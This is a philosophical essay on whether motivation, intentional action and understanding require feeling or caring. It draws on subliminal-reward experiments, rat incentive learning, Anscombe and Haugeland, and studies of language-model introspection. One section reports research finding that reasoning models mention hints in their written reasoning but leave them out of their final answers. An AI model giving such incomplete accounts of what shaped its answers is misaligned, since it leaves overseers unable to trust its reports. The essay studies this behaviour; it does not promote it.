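Researchers can try to change healthy people's motivation without them noticing. Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues did this in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force* (2007). They showed 18 people a picture of a pound coin or a penny and asked them to squeeze a hand grip. The harder people squeezed, the more of the coin's value they could keep. The picture appeared for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds, between patterned images that made it hard to see. At 100 milliseconds people saw the coin nearly every time, but at the two shorter durations they almost always said they had seen nothing.

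People squeezed harder for the pound at all three durations. At 17 milliseconds, none of them did better than chance at guessing which coin it was. Their skin responded more to pounds than to pennies at 100 and 50 milliseconds, but not detectably at 17. Activity in the ventral pallidum, a part of the basal ganglia that seems to help turn expected rewards into effort, followed the same pattern. Awareness of the coins jumped between 50 and 100 milliseconds, while the effects on force, skin response and brain activity grew more gradually.

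People may have felt something about the reward even when it was shown for only 17 milliseconds. The researchers could record skin conductance in only 12 of the 18 people, so they may have missed a small response. They also did not ask people how they felt on each trial, and someone could feel briefly eager without knowing why. The participants knew they were squeezing for money but not how much, so the experiment concerns how hard people try at something they have already decided to do.

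In a later experiment, Schmidt and colleagues flashed coins to one side of the visual field, so that the picture reached one half of the brain first (abstract reprinted in Bownds 2010, *Motivating only half our bodies*). Higher stakes increased the force only in the hand controlled by that half. This makes the effect look less like a person's wanting something. If Ines squeezed harder with her left hand because of a coin she never saw, we wouldn't call the coin her reason, and Davidson would have trouble finding a desire and belief that made sense of the extra force. Part of what we call motivation evidently works without awareness of the reward, but that part may adjust actions without giving people reasons for them.

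The experiments with faces that Mogensen cites address feeling more directly. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, asked people to say whether a neutral face was male or female, just after showing them a happy, angry or neutral face too briefly to notice. The participants then rated their mood and poured themselves a drink. Thirsty people poured and drank more after happy faces and less after angry ones. In a second study, thirsty people were also willing to pay more for the drink after happy faces. The briefly shown faces did not change the feelings participants reported.

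Winkielman and colleagues conclude that an unconscious emotional reaction can influence what people do. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disagrees in *Affective realism*, a page accompanying her book *How Emotions Are Made*. She thinks the participants felt something and were unaware only of its source and effects. Mood ratings can't easily settle the disagreement because, as Mogensen concedes, the feeling may have been too slight to report.

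The effect depended on thirst. Berridge's explanation, in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, is that thirst makes the drink attractive and the faces increase or decrease this attraction. But people usually feel thirst, so the thirsty participants may have poured a drink because they felt thirsty, and the unseen smile only influenced how much. A later study, *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, again found that people consumed more after pleasant faces or pictures than after unpleasant ones. Emotional words tended to have the reverse effect, so the kind of stimulus matters as well as its pleasantness.

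### Wanting and liking

Berridge is best known for arguing that wanting a reward and liking it depend on different brain processes. He puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks when he means these processes. Carruthers summarises the evidence in an unpublished draft, *Liking versus Wanting*, and refers readers to a 2013 chapter by Richard Holton and Berridge. Rats, like human babies, smack their lips at pleasant tastes. Stimulating one small area of a rat's brain strengthens this reaction without making the rat eat more, and suppressing the area weakens the reaction without making it eat less. Stimulating a different area makes the rat eat more vigorously and work harder for food without strengthening its reaction to the taste.

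Something similar may happen in people. In older experiments, patients could press a button that stimulated areas deep in their brains, and some pressed it almost without stopping. The patients showed little sign of enjoyment and mostly reported an urge to press again, although researchers first thought they had found a pleasure centre. Some long-term addicts also go to great lengths to get a drug they no longer expect to enjoy. Carruthers gives a milder example from his own experience of playing solitaire as a break from writing. He decides that a game will be his last, then finds himself starting another, although he is bored and doesn't expect to enjoy winning.

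These cases are strong evidence that people can pursue something without expecting pleasure from it, but not that they can pursue it without feeling anything, since the addict may feel a terrible craving and the patients felt an urge. The cases are therefore compatible with the view that desire is a felt pull that need not involve pleasure. They are harder to square with Smithies's view that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of having it. On that view, an addict who takes no pleasure even in the thought of the drug would not want it, unless the prospect of relief counts as pleasant.

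"Liking" may not be a feeling either. Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, argue that the brain can produce a liking reaction that the person is completely unaware of. A rat that smacks its lips at sugar is reacting positively, but this alone doesn't show that it feels enjoyment.

### Incentive learning in rats

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine's experiments with rats are perhaps the best evidence that feeling plays a role in goal-directed action. Butterfill's lecture notes describe a typical procedure. A rat learns that pressing a lever produces sugar, which it has not tasted before. Then the experimenters make it ill in a different chamber, so that it associates the sugar with sickness. Finally the rat goes back to the lever, which now produces nothing, so any change in how much it presses must come from what it has already learned.

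In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson studied rats that had developed an aversion to sugar after an illness. The rats stopped working for sugar only if they had come into contact with it again after the illness, before going back to the lever. Rats without that contact kept working for sugar they would find disgusting. Dickinson and Balleine concluded that states such as hunger and nausea do not directly change how much an animal values a goal. The animal has to learn the food's new value by experiencing the food while in that state, a process they called incentive learning.

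Patrick Butlin argues in *Affective Experience and Evidence for Animal Consciousness* (2020) that this is especially good evidence of conscious feeling in rats. After the illness, something in the rat already represents sugar as bad, since the rat will be disgusted as soon as it tastes some. This representation has no effect on the system that chooses actions for their results, but that system does take account of how bad sugar is once the rat has tasted it and presumably felt disgust. The natural explanation is that the rat learns from the unpleasant experience that sugar is no longer worth working for. Butterfill suggests that rats and people are aware of hunger and revulsion because this awareness lets their preferences keep track of the body's needs, though only loosely.

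In *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017), Butlin uses incentive learning to distinguish desires from basic drives, which influence action in different ways. He classes hunger as a drive, and a rat may have to eat a food while hungry before it wants that food more.

The argument's weak step is inferring that the rat had to feel disgust because it had to taste the sugar. Tasting the sugar also sends the brain a signal that the sugar is bad, and that signal might change the rat's preferences whether or not the rat felt anything. Carruthers (2023) notes in *On Valence* that animals and people can learn the value of things from stimuli they are not conscious of. Butterfill quotes another difficulty from the original research. Tasting the sugar again affected the rats' lever pressing differently from their visits to the food tray, and the theory gave no obvious reason for the difference.

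A bodily need can redirect behaviour without a new taste experience. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a forum post, discusses work by Mike Robinson and Berridge with rats that had never lacked salt. The rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they kept away from the lever. When the researchers then deprived them of salt, the rats at once approached the lever and nibbled it, before tasting the water in their new state. Approaching a signal is simpler than pressing a lever to get a result, so this doesn't refute Dickinson and Balleine.

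In his unpublished draft, Carruthers reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Butlin's. He infers that seeing the lever simply activates the goal of getting sugar, because sugar was good in the past, and that the rat neither pictures the sugar nor feels anything about it. People who fall ill after eating a chicken salad may be unable to bear the thought of chicken for weeks. If the rat had imagined the sugar and felt disgust in the same way, he argues, it would have stopped pressing without tasting the sugar again. The two readings are compatible, because the rat may need a feeling to learn what sugar is worth and then act on what it has learned without any feeling at the time.

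### Whether feelings drive human decisions

Carruthers thinks that rats can pursue goals in this way, but he gives pleasure and displeasure a part in almost every human decision. He defends this view in *Human Motives* (2024) and *Explaining Our Actions* (2025), and outlines it in *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarizes part of the later book. Suppose Ines is choosing between two trains. Imagining the crowds on the early one feels slightly unpleasant, and imagining running late in Berlin if she takes the later one feels much worse. Her brain responds to each thought as it would to the event itself, only less strongly, and she takes the early train. For Carruthers, a desire is a representation of an outcome with some pleasure built into it, and the pleasure represents how good the outcome would be.

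If he is right, a person with no pleasure or displeasure would find it very hard to decide anything in the usual human way, and the professor's empty days are less surprising. But his theory doesn't show that motivation must be felt, for two reasons. First, he holds that pleasure can be unconscious, and his example is the signals the gut sends to the brain in response to sugar and fat. Second, he says that pleasure doesn't produce action directly. It helps settle which option a person chooses, and the resulting intention produces the action. According to *On Valence*, the brain handles pleasure and intention in largely separate areas.

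Carruthers therefore holds that the world is supposed to match our intentions, not our desires. This doesn't undermine Smith's argument, which was about whatever state gives an agent a goal. Smith could call Carruthers's intention a desire in the thin sense without changing the rest of the theory.

Suri, in *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, suggests that feelings may accompany motivated action without causing it. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet it is more likely to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food when it is hungry. Suri doubts that the worm feels anything like human determination. He suggests that in people, one brain process produces both the action and the feeling, and that we mistake the feeling for the cause because the two go together so closely.

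The worm is good evidence that need can change behaviour without rich feeling, but it does little to show that human feelings do nothing, since people might use feelings to do what worms do without them. Pessiglione and colleagues' results fit Suri's view, because effort did not suddenly begin when people became aware of the coin. They fit Carruthers's view equally well if the unseen coin caused a little unconscious pleasure. Deciding between the two views would require removing a feeling while leaving the rest of the brain unchanged, and nobody knows how to do that.

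Even if Carruthers is right about nearly every decision people make, he has described only how humans come to have and pursue their goals. An electric car would still be a car if almost every other car ran on petrol and stopped when it ran out. Similarly, feeling may be how humans are motivated to act without being essential to motivation.

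## Whether intentional action requires awareness of what one is doing

The people who squeezed harder for a pound coin they had not seen still knew that they were squeezing a hand grip. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) made this kind of knowledge central to intentional action. If she was right, a being without feelings could still act intentionally, but not if it had to find out what it was doing by observation, as a bystander would.

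### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe says that intentional actions are those "to which a certain sense of the question 'Why?' is given application" (quoted in Frey 2023). In this sense, the question asks for a reason for acting, and the agent's answer shows whether it applies. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention* gives the example of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's. Asked why he is sawing Smith's plank, he will say that he didn't know he was, so the question does not apply. He is therefore not sawing Smith's plank intentionally, although he is sawing a plank intentionally and there is only one plank.

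The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* lists other answers that show an action was not intentional, such as "I only noticed that I was doing it". The question does apply if the man says that he is making a shelf, or that he is sawing out of curiosity. It even applies if he says "for no particular reason", because he accepts that he might have had one. But knowing about a movement without observing it is not enough to make the movement intentional. People falling asleep can tell that a leg has jerked without looking at it, but they cannot give a reason for the jerk.

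Anscombe's main example is a man pumping water into the tank that supplies a house. He knows the water is poisoned and wants to kill the people who live there. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, he says he is pumping. If we ask why he is pumping, he says he is refilling the tank, and so on until he reaches the poisoning. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such questions reveal an order among the descriptions of what he is doing. He may also be casting a shadow on the rock behind him, but he isn't doing that in order to do any of the rest.

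In another version, the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. If that is true, he is pumping intentionally but not poisoning anyone intentionally. This is a claim about what he intends, and he may still be very much to blame.

Anscombe denied that an action is made intentional by some extra feature present at the time. Her example of a man whose arm movement both pumps water and casts a shadow helps to show why. Any inner push that accompanies the movement accompanies both the pumping and the shadow-casting, yet he is doing only the pumping on purpose.

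Anscombe thought that acting for a purpose involves wanting something, but she set aside the feeling of desire. She wrote that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get. A dog that smells meat behind a door and scratches at the door wants the meat, because it moves towards the meat and has some awareness that the meat is there. We don't have to ask how the dog feels. This is close to a thin desire, but Anscombe asked more of people. According to *On Desiring the Desirable* (Bond, 1981), she held that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". She would have found Radio Man's wanting unintelligible because he could not say what is good about a radio being on, not because his wanting lacked a feeling.

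The man at the pump can say what he is doing without looking. Anscombe compared this practical knowledge to that of someone who directs a building project by giving orders, without seeing the site or getting reports. If the builders follow the orders, the director knows what they are doing. The building takes its shape from what the director has in mind, so the director's knowledge does not come from the building. *The Efficacy of the Good* (O’Connell, 2018) explains that Anscombe called practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands", and that her interpreters take this to mean it gives the action its form, rather than setting the body moving as Davidson's causes do.

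Anscombe makes the same point with her example of a shopper and a detective who records what he buys. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she was contrasting two ways of knowing what goes into the basket. The detective can fail to know by writing down the wrong thing, and the shopper by buying margarine when butter is on the list. Later writers have used the example to contrast desires with beliefs instead.

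### Ten carbon copies

Davidson offered a counterexample, which Shepherd and Carter (2022) quote. A man presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten legible carbon copies, but he has no idea whether the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. Davidson says that if the man is in fact producing ten copies, he is "certainly doing it intentionally". If Davidson is right, people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it.

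One reply is that the man is intentionally *trying* to make ten copies, but not intentionally making them. This would be right if he were unlikely to succeed, just as a woman who bets on a horse that happens to win doesn't intentionally pick the winner. It is less convincing if he usually manages eight or nine and has pressed extra hard to get ten.

Another reply is that the man does know. Suppose he will check the sheets when he finishes and write out another set if the tenth is too faint. Then he is making ten copies, and he knows it. This also helps with an objection Kneer considers in *Success and Knowledge in action*, that nobody can know they are bringing about a result while their success is still undecided. As O’Connell observes, a person can be walking to school without having walked there yet. But Davidson could stipulate that this is the last of the carbon paper. The man then has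 only one chance, and whether he is making ten copies depends on sheets he can't see.

Defenders of Anscombe would give up too much if they claimed only that the man knows what he intends, because Anscombe meant practical knowledge to be knowledge of what is happening. Ozaltun quotes John McDowell, who insists that an agent has such knowledge only if what the agent says is happening is happening. *What is the moral of Davidson's carbon copier?* argues that the original thesis is still worth keeping.

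The example refutes only a strong version of the thesis. The man knows that he is writing and pressing hard, even though he doesn't know every description under which his action is intentional. If he had thought his hand was resting on the desk, he would not have been making copies intentionally, even if copies came out. Davidson himself accepted in another essay that agents must know what they are doing under some description.

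This weaker requirement need not exclude animals that cannot answer questions. Anscombe allowed that we can ask why a cat is crouching and answer that it is stalking a bird. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, imagines a cat that gives up stalking a pigeon when a large dog appears. The cat does not judge, as a child might, that the dog is a reason to retreat, but O'Brien sees good grounds for counting both the cat and the child as intentional agents.

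### Experience and subjectivity

John Searle connected intentional action more closely with consciousness. In *Intentionality* (1983), he discussed a patient of William James's who had no sensation in one arm. The patient was told to raise the arm with his eyes closed while somebody secretly held it down, and was surprised when he opened his eyes and saw that it had not moved. Searle said the patient had the experience of acting without the movement. When the surgeon Wilder Penfield made patients' hands move by stimulating their brains, they lacked this experience and said that Penfield had done it.

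These cases show that people can usually tell acting from being moved, but not that every intentional action comes with an experience of acting. Searle agreed that people sometimes act intentionally without this experience. He later argued that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. By this test, a person's unnoticed intentions can still count as mental, but a machine that could never be conscious would have no intentions.

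In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward requires an agent to have some form of subjectivity, but doesn't require each of its actions to involve it. She says the agent must also be able to move at least part of its body, have simple states such as wanting and perceiving, and settle for itself some of what its body does. Many animals meet these conditions.

An example of O'Brien's shows the appeal of Steward's view. A designer gives a computer a desire-like state, which in certain circumstances the computer has an 80 per cent chance of suppressing and a 20 per cent chance of acting on. The designer has not determined which will happen, but the computer doesn't seem to be in control either, and seems to be a place where things happen rather than something that does them.

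Yet giving the computer experiences would not obviously help. It might feel the desire and then feel it disappear, without controlling either. The computer seems to lack a way for its goals and information to determine which of the two happens. Subjectivity may matter for other reasons, but this example doesn't show that control depends on it.

### A company that sues a rival

Dennett judged whether a system has beliefs and desires only by how well attributing them to it predicts its behaviour, so the system need not have experiences. He called this taking the "intentional stance" towards a system. List adds that we should credit a system with choices only if this explains its behaviour clearly better than a description that doesn't mention them. We can explain a thermostat perfectly well as a mechanical device, and List thinks the same is true of a simple chess computer.

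If intentional action doesn't require experience, an agent need not be a single organism. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that companies and states can be intentional agents if their organisation allows them to form beliefs and goals and act on them. Majority voting can give a group inconsistent views even when each member is consistent, so a company's beliefs may not simply be those of its members. Suppose three directors agree that their company should sue a rival only if the rival copied its design and the company can afford the case.

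| | Did the rival copy? | Can we afford it? | Should we sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board could avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the first two questions and accepting whatever follows. The company would then sue, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. So we cannot always work out a company's view on a question by counting its members' views on it.

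Even if nobody involved is angry with the rival, Dennett and List can say that the company is suing on purpose, because its goals and beliefs explain why it hires lawyers, carries on when a director leaves and drops the case if the rival offers enough money. Searle thought that people can intend things together, but that these intentions exist only in individual minds, so for him the company has none of its own. The company also fails Steward's conditions, since it is not a subject and has no body to move. It is less clear what Anscombe's account implies. The chair can say without investigating why the company is suing, much as the director of the building project can say what is going up, but this knowledge belongs to the chair, not the company.

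Searle could add that the directors all intend to abide by the vote, so the lawsuit still results from conscious people's intentions. That is true, but if we mention only what each director thinks about suing, the lawsuit looks like a mistake. We understand it once we know what the company accepted and what it was trying to achieve. This doesn't mean that the company feels anger, even if a newspaper calls it furious.

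List applies the same reasoning to AI systems, which are made of electronic parts rather than people. He asks whether a system has goals and beliefs, whether it chooses between options and whether its goals control what it does. A goal controls an action if the system would not have acted without the goal, and would also have acted on the goal in similar circumstances. By this standard, Tom's goal for the booking program plausibly controls the purchase of the ticket. List does not require consciousness, because he prefers definitions with as few requirements as possible.

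One can accept that companies act intentionally and still reject this extension. A company has conscious members who understand what it is doing, but the booking program has none. Tom is conscious, but he never thought of taking the train. List would reply that the organisation of the parts matters, not whether they are conscious, which is what Searle denied.

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, also explains agency without appealing to consciousness, and treats self-awareness as a further condition for being a person. Ward points out that language models sometimes change their behaviour because of irrelevant details in a prompt. This is evidence against agency on List's view too, since a system's goals do not control its behaviour if the layout of a question can change what it does.

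### Asking a language model whether it meant a word

A language model can easily answer the question "Why?". If Tom asks the booking program why it opened the timetable, it will probably reply that it was looking for a way to get him to Berlin. But its input includes a record of its earlier steps, and it could give the same answer after reading a record of another program's steps. Anscombe held that someone who has to work out what he is doing from such evidence is not doing it intentionally. So we need to know whether a model's answers about itself depend on anything besides the text it can read.

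*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this on several versions of Anthropic's model Claude. As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations, and some patterns in them correspond to concepts. Lindsey could therefore add the pattern for a concept such as "bread" to the activations without changing the text.

In one experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey then filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. The model typically answered that it was an accident. Lindsey repeated the test, but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply. The model now tended to answer that it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought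 of it.

Lindsey tried this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The added pattern had to match the word in the reply, and adding it after the reply did not have a similar effect. The text was the same throughout, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal state. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are very unreliable. In another experiment, even under the best conditions, these models noticed and named an added concept only about 20 per cent of the time.

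G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. For example, they asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then asked whether somebody else had written the start of its answer. When the model had answered freely, it correctly reported that nobody had. When they replaced the stored activations for the request with those for a request to describe haggis, it wrongly reported that somebody had. They produced this mistake on all eight topics they tried.

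They could also produce the opposite mistake, making the model treat their words as its own. When they had written the start of the answer, the model put the probability that they had done so at between 56 and 99 per cent across five subjects. After they changed the stored activations to match the words they had supplied, the probability fell below 1 per cent in four subjects and to 16 per cent in the other. The change worked even when they made it after the answer was complete. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with a stored intention only when it needs to report on that answer. People may be similar, since the man at the pump need not be thinking about what he is doing until somebody asks.

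Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are sceptical about the related experiments in which models report concepts added to their activations. They suspected that models were detecting only that something was odd, so they included trials in which they left the activations alone and put a strange instruction in the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported interference with their activations in these trials. When the researchers offered "a change to the prompt" as a separate answer, neither model reliably distinguished the two kinds of interference.

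Two other papers suggest that noticing interference and naming it are separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models on 821 concepts and found that they often noticed an added concept but named the wrong one. Neither model reported an added concept when there was none. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces noticing and naming to different circuits. It also reports that, after a little extra training, a model noticed interference up to 95.5 per cent of the time and named the concept 71.2 per cent of the time.

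The objection about oddness is weaker against the experiments on intended words. Here the objection would be that the model disowns "bread" because the word is surprising, and that adding the pattern only makes it less surprising. G. and Lindsey tested this explanation in Llama by dividing their change to the activations into a part related to surprise and a part unrelated to it. Only the unrelated part affected the model's report, and it had the full effect. This is good evidence that the model was comparing the answer with something specific, rather than only registering that it was surprising.

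Singh and colleagues would still ask whether the model represents its own intention *as* an intention, or just uses it in a calculation. Anscombe's account may not require such a representation, because she did not think that people know what they are doing by inspecting their minds. A model that inspected its earlier activations would be observing itself, though from the inside. Practical knowledge would require the same intention to guide both what the model writes and what it can say about its writing. G. and Lindsey found that trained models usually settle on a topic before they produce the first word, which fits this description. But in the clearest trials, they changed the stored activations after the model had answered, so those trials show only that the stored intention affects the model's report.

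### When the stated reason leaves something out

A model might know what it is doing and still give the wrong reason for it. Researchers test this by adding a hint about the answer to a question and checking whether the model mentions the hint. Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, so they can mention the hint in the reasoning, the answer or both.

*Lie to Me* (2026) found that three models acknowledged hints far more often in their written reasoning than in their answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93 per cent of its written reasoning but in none of its answers. The figures were 97.8 and 3 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash, and 97.8 and 5.3 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were also less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules.

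Exact rates of honesty are hard to establish, since two automatic methods of judging whether the models acknowledged the hints gave overall figures of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. But this disagreement is much too small to explain a fall from 93 per cent to zero. These models usually mentioned the hint in their written reasoning, so its absence from the answer doesn't show that they had no access to it. Someone who reads only the answer will still get an incomplete account of what influenced it.

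People also give reasons that leave out what motivated them, as Singh and colleagues note in discussing the psychology of self-report. Anscombe did not think the man at the pump could settle what he intended just by saying he was only doing his job. If he stops pumping when he learns that the water is clean, we have good reason to disbelieve him. We can check a model's explanation in much the same way, by removing the hint and seeing whether its answer changes.

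## Whether understanding requires that something matters

Even if Tom's booking program always reported its reasons accurately, a critic could still say that it doesn't understand what it says, because nothing matters to it. The best-known argument for this view is in the philosopher John Haugeland's 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", which says that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Haugeland had in mind programs that followed hand-written rules and failed on quite simple passages. Language models can handle much harder ones, so either he was wrong or handling a passage is not the same as understanding it.

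### The rat up the trouser leg

Haugeland thought that readers need to consider much more than the words of a text. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", readers can't tell from grammar and a dictionary whether the coat or the bathtub was wet, so they have to know what people do with wet coats.

Other passages make sense only as part of a whole situation. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, reproduces Haugeland's story about Khoja, who looks down a well and sees the moon. He throws in a hook to rescue it, but the hook catches on a rock. He pulls until it comes loose and he falls on his back. Looking up, he is proud to see the moon back in the sky. The story never mentions a reflection, so the reader has to work out what Khoja believes and see that he is wrong.

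Haugeland's argument about caring depends on a different kind of story. A friend of his had a white rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that she might have crushed it by moving. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. A translator has to choose among German words for "sheepishly" that suggest simple-mindedness, stupidity or bashfulness. Haugeland says that only somebody who appreciates how embarrassing the incident was could choose correctly. He adds that only a being with a sense of itself that matters to it, and that events can compromise, can be embarrassed.

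The argument has three premises:

1. To understand ordinary talk, one must often grasp what is at stake for the people in it, such as their pride or their guilt.
2. Only a being that cares about who it is, as something that lasts through time, can grasp this.
3. Computers don't care about who or what they are.

It follows that computers do not understand ordinary talk.

Haugeland exempted a few narrow activities from the first premise, such as playing chess and making airline reservations, so it might not apply to Tom's program. But Tom's request could involve more than a time and a place. If he is going to Berlin to apologise to a client, arriving ten minutes late might be worse than not going at all, and a good human assistant would see that.

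The premise about caring doesn't require readers to have experienced what they read about. In another of Haugeland's examples, Ralph asks Lucifer how he came to lose his place in heaven. Lucifer sits on a rock and has Ralph praise him for hours. When Ralph gets bored and suggests taking turns, Lucifer sighs that this was all he had said. The joke is partly that Lucifer passes off a cataclysmic betrayal as a slip anyone could make. We haven't rebelled against God, but according to the Lancaster notes, we understand the joke because we have felt guilty about smaller things and wanted to play them down.

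If people can understand Lucifer's guilt from their own small guilt, they can understand what is at stake for somebody without having the same thing at stake themselves. It is hard to say how different the stakes can be. A person who had never felt guilty, but who knew what it was to lose a friend's respect, could presumably follow the joke too. Haugeland's argument requires that a being with nothing at stake could not begin to understand what is at stake for others. His examples support this only if having something at stake is the only way to learn what embarrasses people, and in 1979 it was hard to think of another.

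### Care and relevance

Haugeland says little in his essay about what it is to give a damn. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, explains it through the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's notion of care, drawing on Haugeland's later writing about Heidegger. For Heidegger, a human being is a being whose own existence is an issue for it. He calls the structure of such an existence care, and it involves past, future and present at once.

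When Ines reads about the cancellation, she already has a job and obligations, not all of which she chose. She reads the notice in light of what she is trying to do and to be, such as someone her colleagues can rely on. She is also busy with the things in front of her, such as the timetable and the booking page. All three hold at the same time, and the cancellation is bad news for her only because of all of them together.

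Without Why's *AI's Indifferent Intelligence*, a 2026 post by a philosopher in Haugeland's tradition, describes care as a way of being involved in the world, so that some things matter and others are trivial. Care in this sense is different from worry or affection. It is also more than practical skill, since a robot could handle a hammer perfectly and not care whether anything got built. Hooke, in *Heidegger's Concept of Understanding*, points out that practical understanding is not the final level of Heidegger's analysis.

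Something might therefore matter to a being that feels nothing. Chalmers's unfeeling Vulcan epidemiologist might judge her conduct by whether she is doing her work properly. Heidegger's followers may hesitate to say that she cares, because they connect care closely with moods. According to the Lancaster notes, Haugeland also denies that thinking can be separated from feeling where language is concerned. Still, she could care about her standing as a scientist without feeling anything about it, and that might be enough for her to see why the woman with the rat was embarrassed. If so, understanding could require caring but not feeling.

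Haugeland was one of the first doctoral students of Hubert Dreyfus, who had already used Heidegger's ideas to criticise artificial intelligence. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the last edition of a book first published in 1972, examined how people know what is relevant. Ines knows thousands of facts when she reads the notice, but she thinks at once of the trains, without first considering and rejecting the colour of the departures board. A program that stores facts in a list needs rules for choosing which to consult, then further rules for when those rules apply, and so on. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, skills and concerns already make some things stand out.

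In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, a chapter of the book, he suggested that detached, logical thinking might depend on more involved forms of intelligence. He found it ironic that computers were good at logic, supposedly the higher function, but poor at recognising patterns, which animals can do.

Computers are now good at both. The Blog of the APA's *What Hegel Has to Teach Us About AI* (2023) notes that Dreyfus and Haugeland can look like relics of the time before deep learning, the method of training large neural networks. Dreyfus was largely right about rules, since programs became good at ordinary language when engineers stopped writing out common sense by hand and let networks learn from examples. But this success counts against his view that relevance depends on concern. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to calculate how much each earlier word should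 influence what comes next, and this usually picks out the details that matter to a reader.

Dreyfus could reply that the model gets its sense of relevance from text by people who had already picked out what mattered to them, so it may fail where people's concerns have changed or nobody has written about them. That is possible, but the model would still be selecting relevant facts without any concern of its own, which he thought was impossible.

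### Whether language models refute Haugeland

Lemelin reports that ChatGPT readily identifies the raincoat as the wet thing, and explains that a wet bathtub would be no clear reason to leave a coat there. Researchers had built a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, from sentences like this. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the test-taker must say what "it" refers to. In 2023 several of these researchers, including the long-standing critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, conceded that language models had defeated the challenge, although others questioned whether it had ever tested common sense.

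The rat example is no harder for current models. They can translate "sheepishly" with a word such as *verlegen*, which means embarrassed, and explain why the passers-by clapped. Haugeland could not easily have dismissed this. According to Lancaster University, he recommended language as a test of machine intelligence partly because the test is so clear. The test is whether a machine can use a text to answer the questions that competent people could answer from it. The choice of a German word was supposed to show whether a translator had noticed the embarrassment.

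If the premise about caring means that a being with nothing at stake could not tell what is embarrassing, language models are a counterexample, unless something is at stake for them. They learned in a way that Haugeland did not foresee, from an enormous amount of writing by people who did give a damn. Those writers may still have had to care for there to be anything to learn.

Lemelin accepts that the models perform well but denies that they understand. He thinks caring changes what reading is, and is not just an ingredient that humans add to skills they share with a model. He draws on Matthew Boyle, who argues that being rational changes what perceiving is, so human perception is not animal perception with reason placed on top. On Lemelin's account, a person and a model may give identical answers about the rat and still be doing different things. He rejects the comparison that the model's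 defenders often make with birds and aeroplanes, which both fly but by different means. In his view a model has no world in which it could encounter rats or jeans *as* rats or jeans.

This defence keeps Haugeland's conclusion but gives up his test, because no translation, however good, would count as evidence that the translator understood. The story of the rat then no longer supports the conclusion, since it was meant to show that something would go wrong if the translator didn't care. Lemelin needs a different reason for saying that a reader who cares and a model that doesn't care differ in what they understand, not just in how they feel about it or what they do next.

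Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, take an "enactive" approach, on which language is something people do together and meaning arises in situations where things matter to those involved. Someone at a job interview, for example, is managing a relationship as well as producing sentences. They think the simplest real use of language is more like a parent's exchanges with a baby who cannot yet talk than like writing grammatical text. They consider a body, participation in shared activities and vulnerability essential to language, and language models lack all three.

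They compare studying a model to learn about human language with studying an airliner to learn about hummingbirds. This is a good reason not to assume that models use language as people do. But an airliner does fly, so the comparison doesn't rule out that a model understands what it reads in some other way.

### Being answerable for mistakes

Haugeland's later work contains a more promising argument, about error. To understand something, one must be able to get it right or wrong, and what is right cannot be whatever one says, or even whatever everyone says. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a discussion of Haugeland's book *Having Thought*, explains that unless a whole community can misidentify an object, we lose the idea that objects are independent of what we think about them.

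According to Lemelin, Haugeland's answer is that people take responsibility for getting things right. Suppose a biologist studying cell division cannot repeat an earlier result. If she cares about getting it right, she won't just report whichever result she prefers. She will check her method, and if the trouble persists, she may have to question assumptions on which her whole field depends. This puts her at risk too, because "Who, after all, are you, professionally, if your professional specialty dies?" She cares whether she is a good biologist, so she is willing to revise her beliefs when the cells don't behave as she expected. By contrast, a thermometer that reads two degrees too high is wrong only by our standards, and being wrong makes no difference to it.

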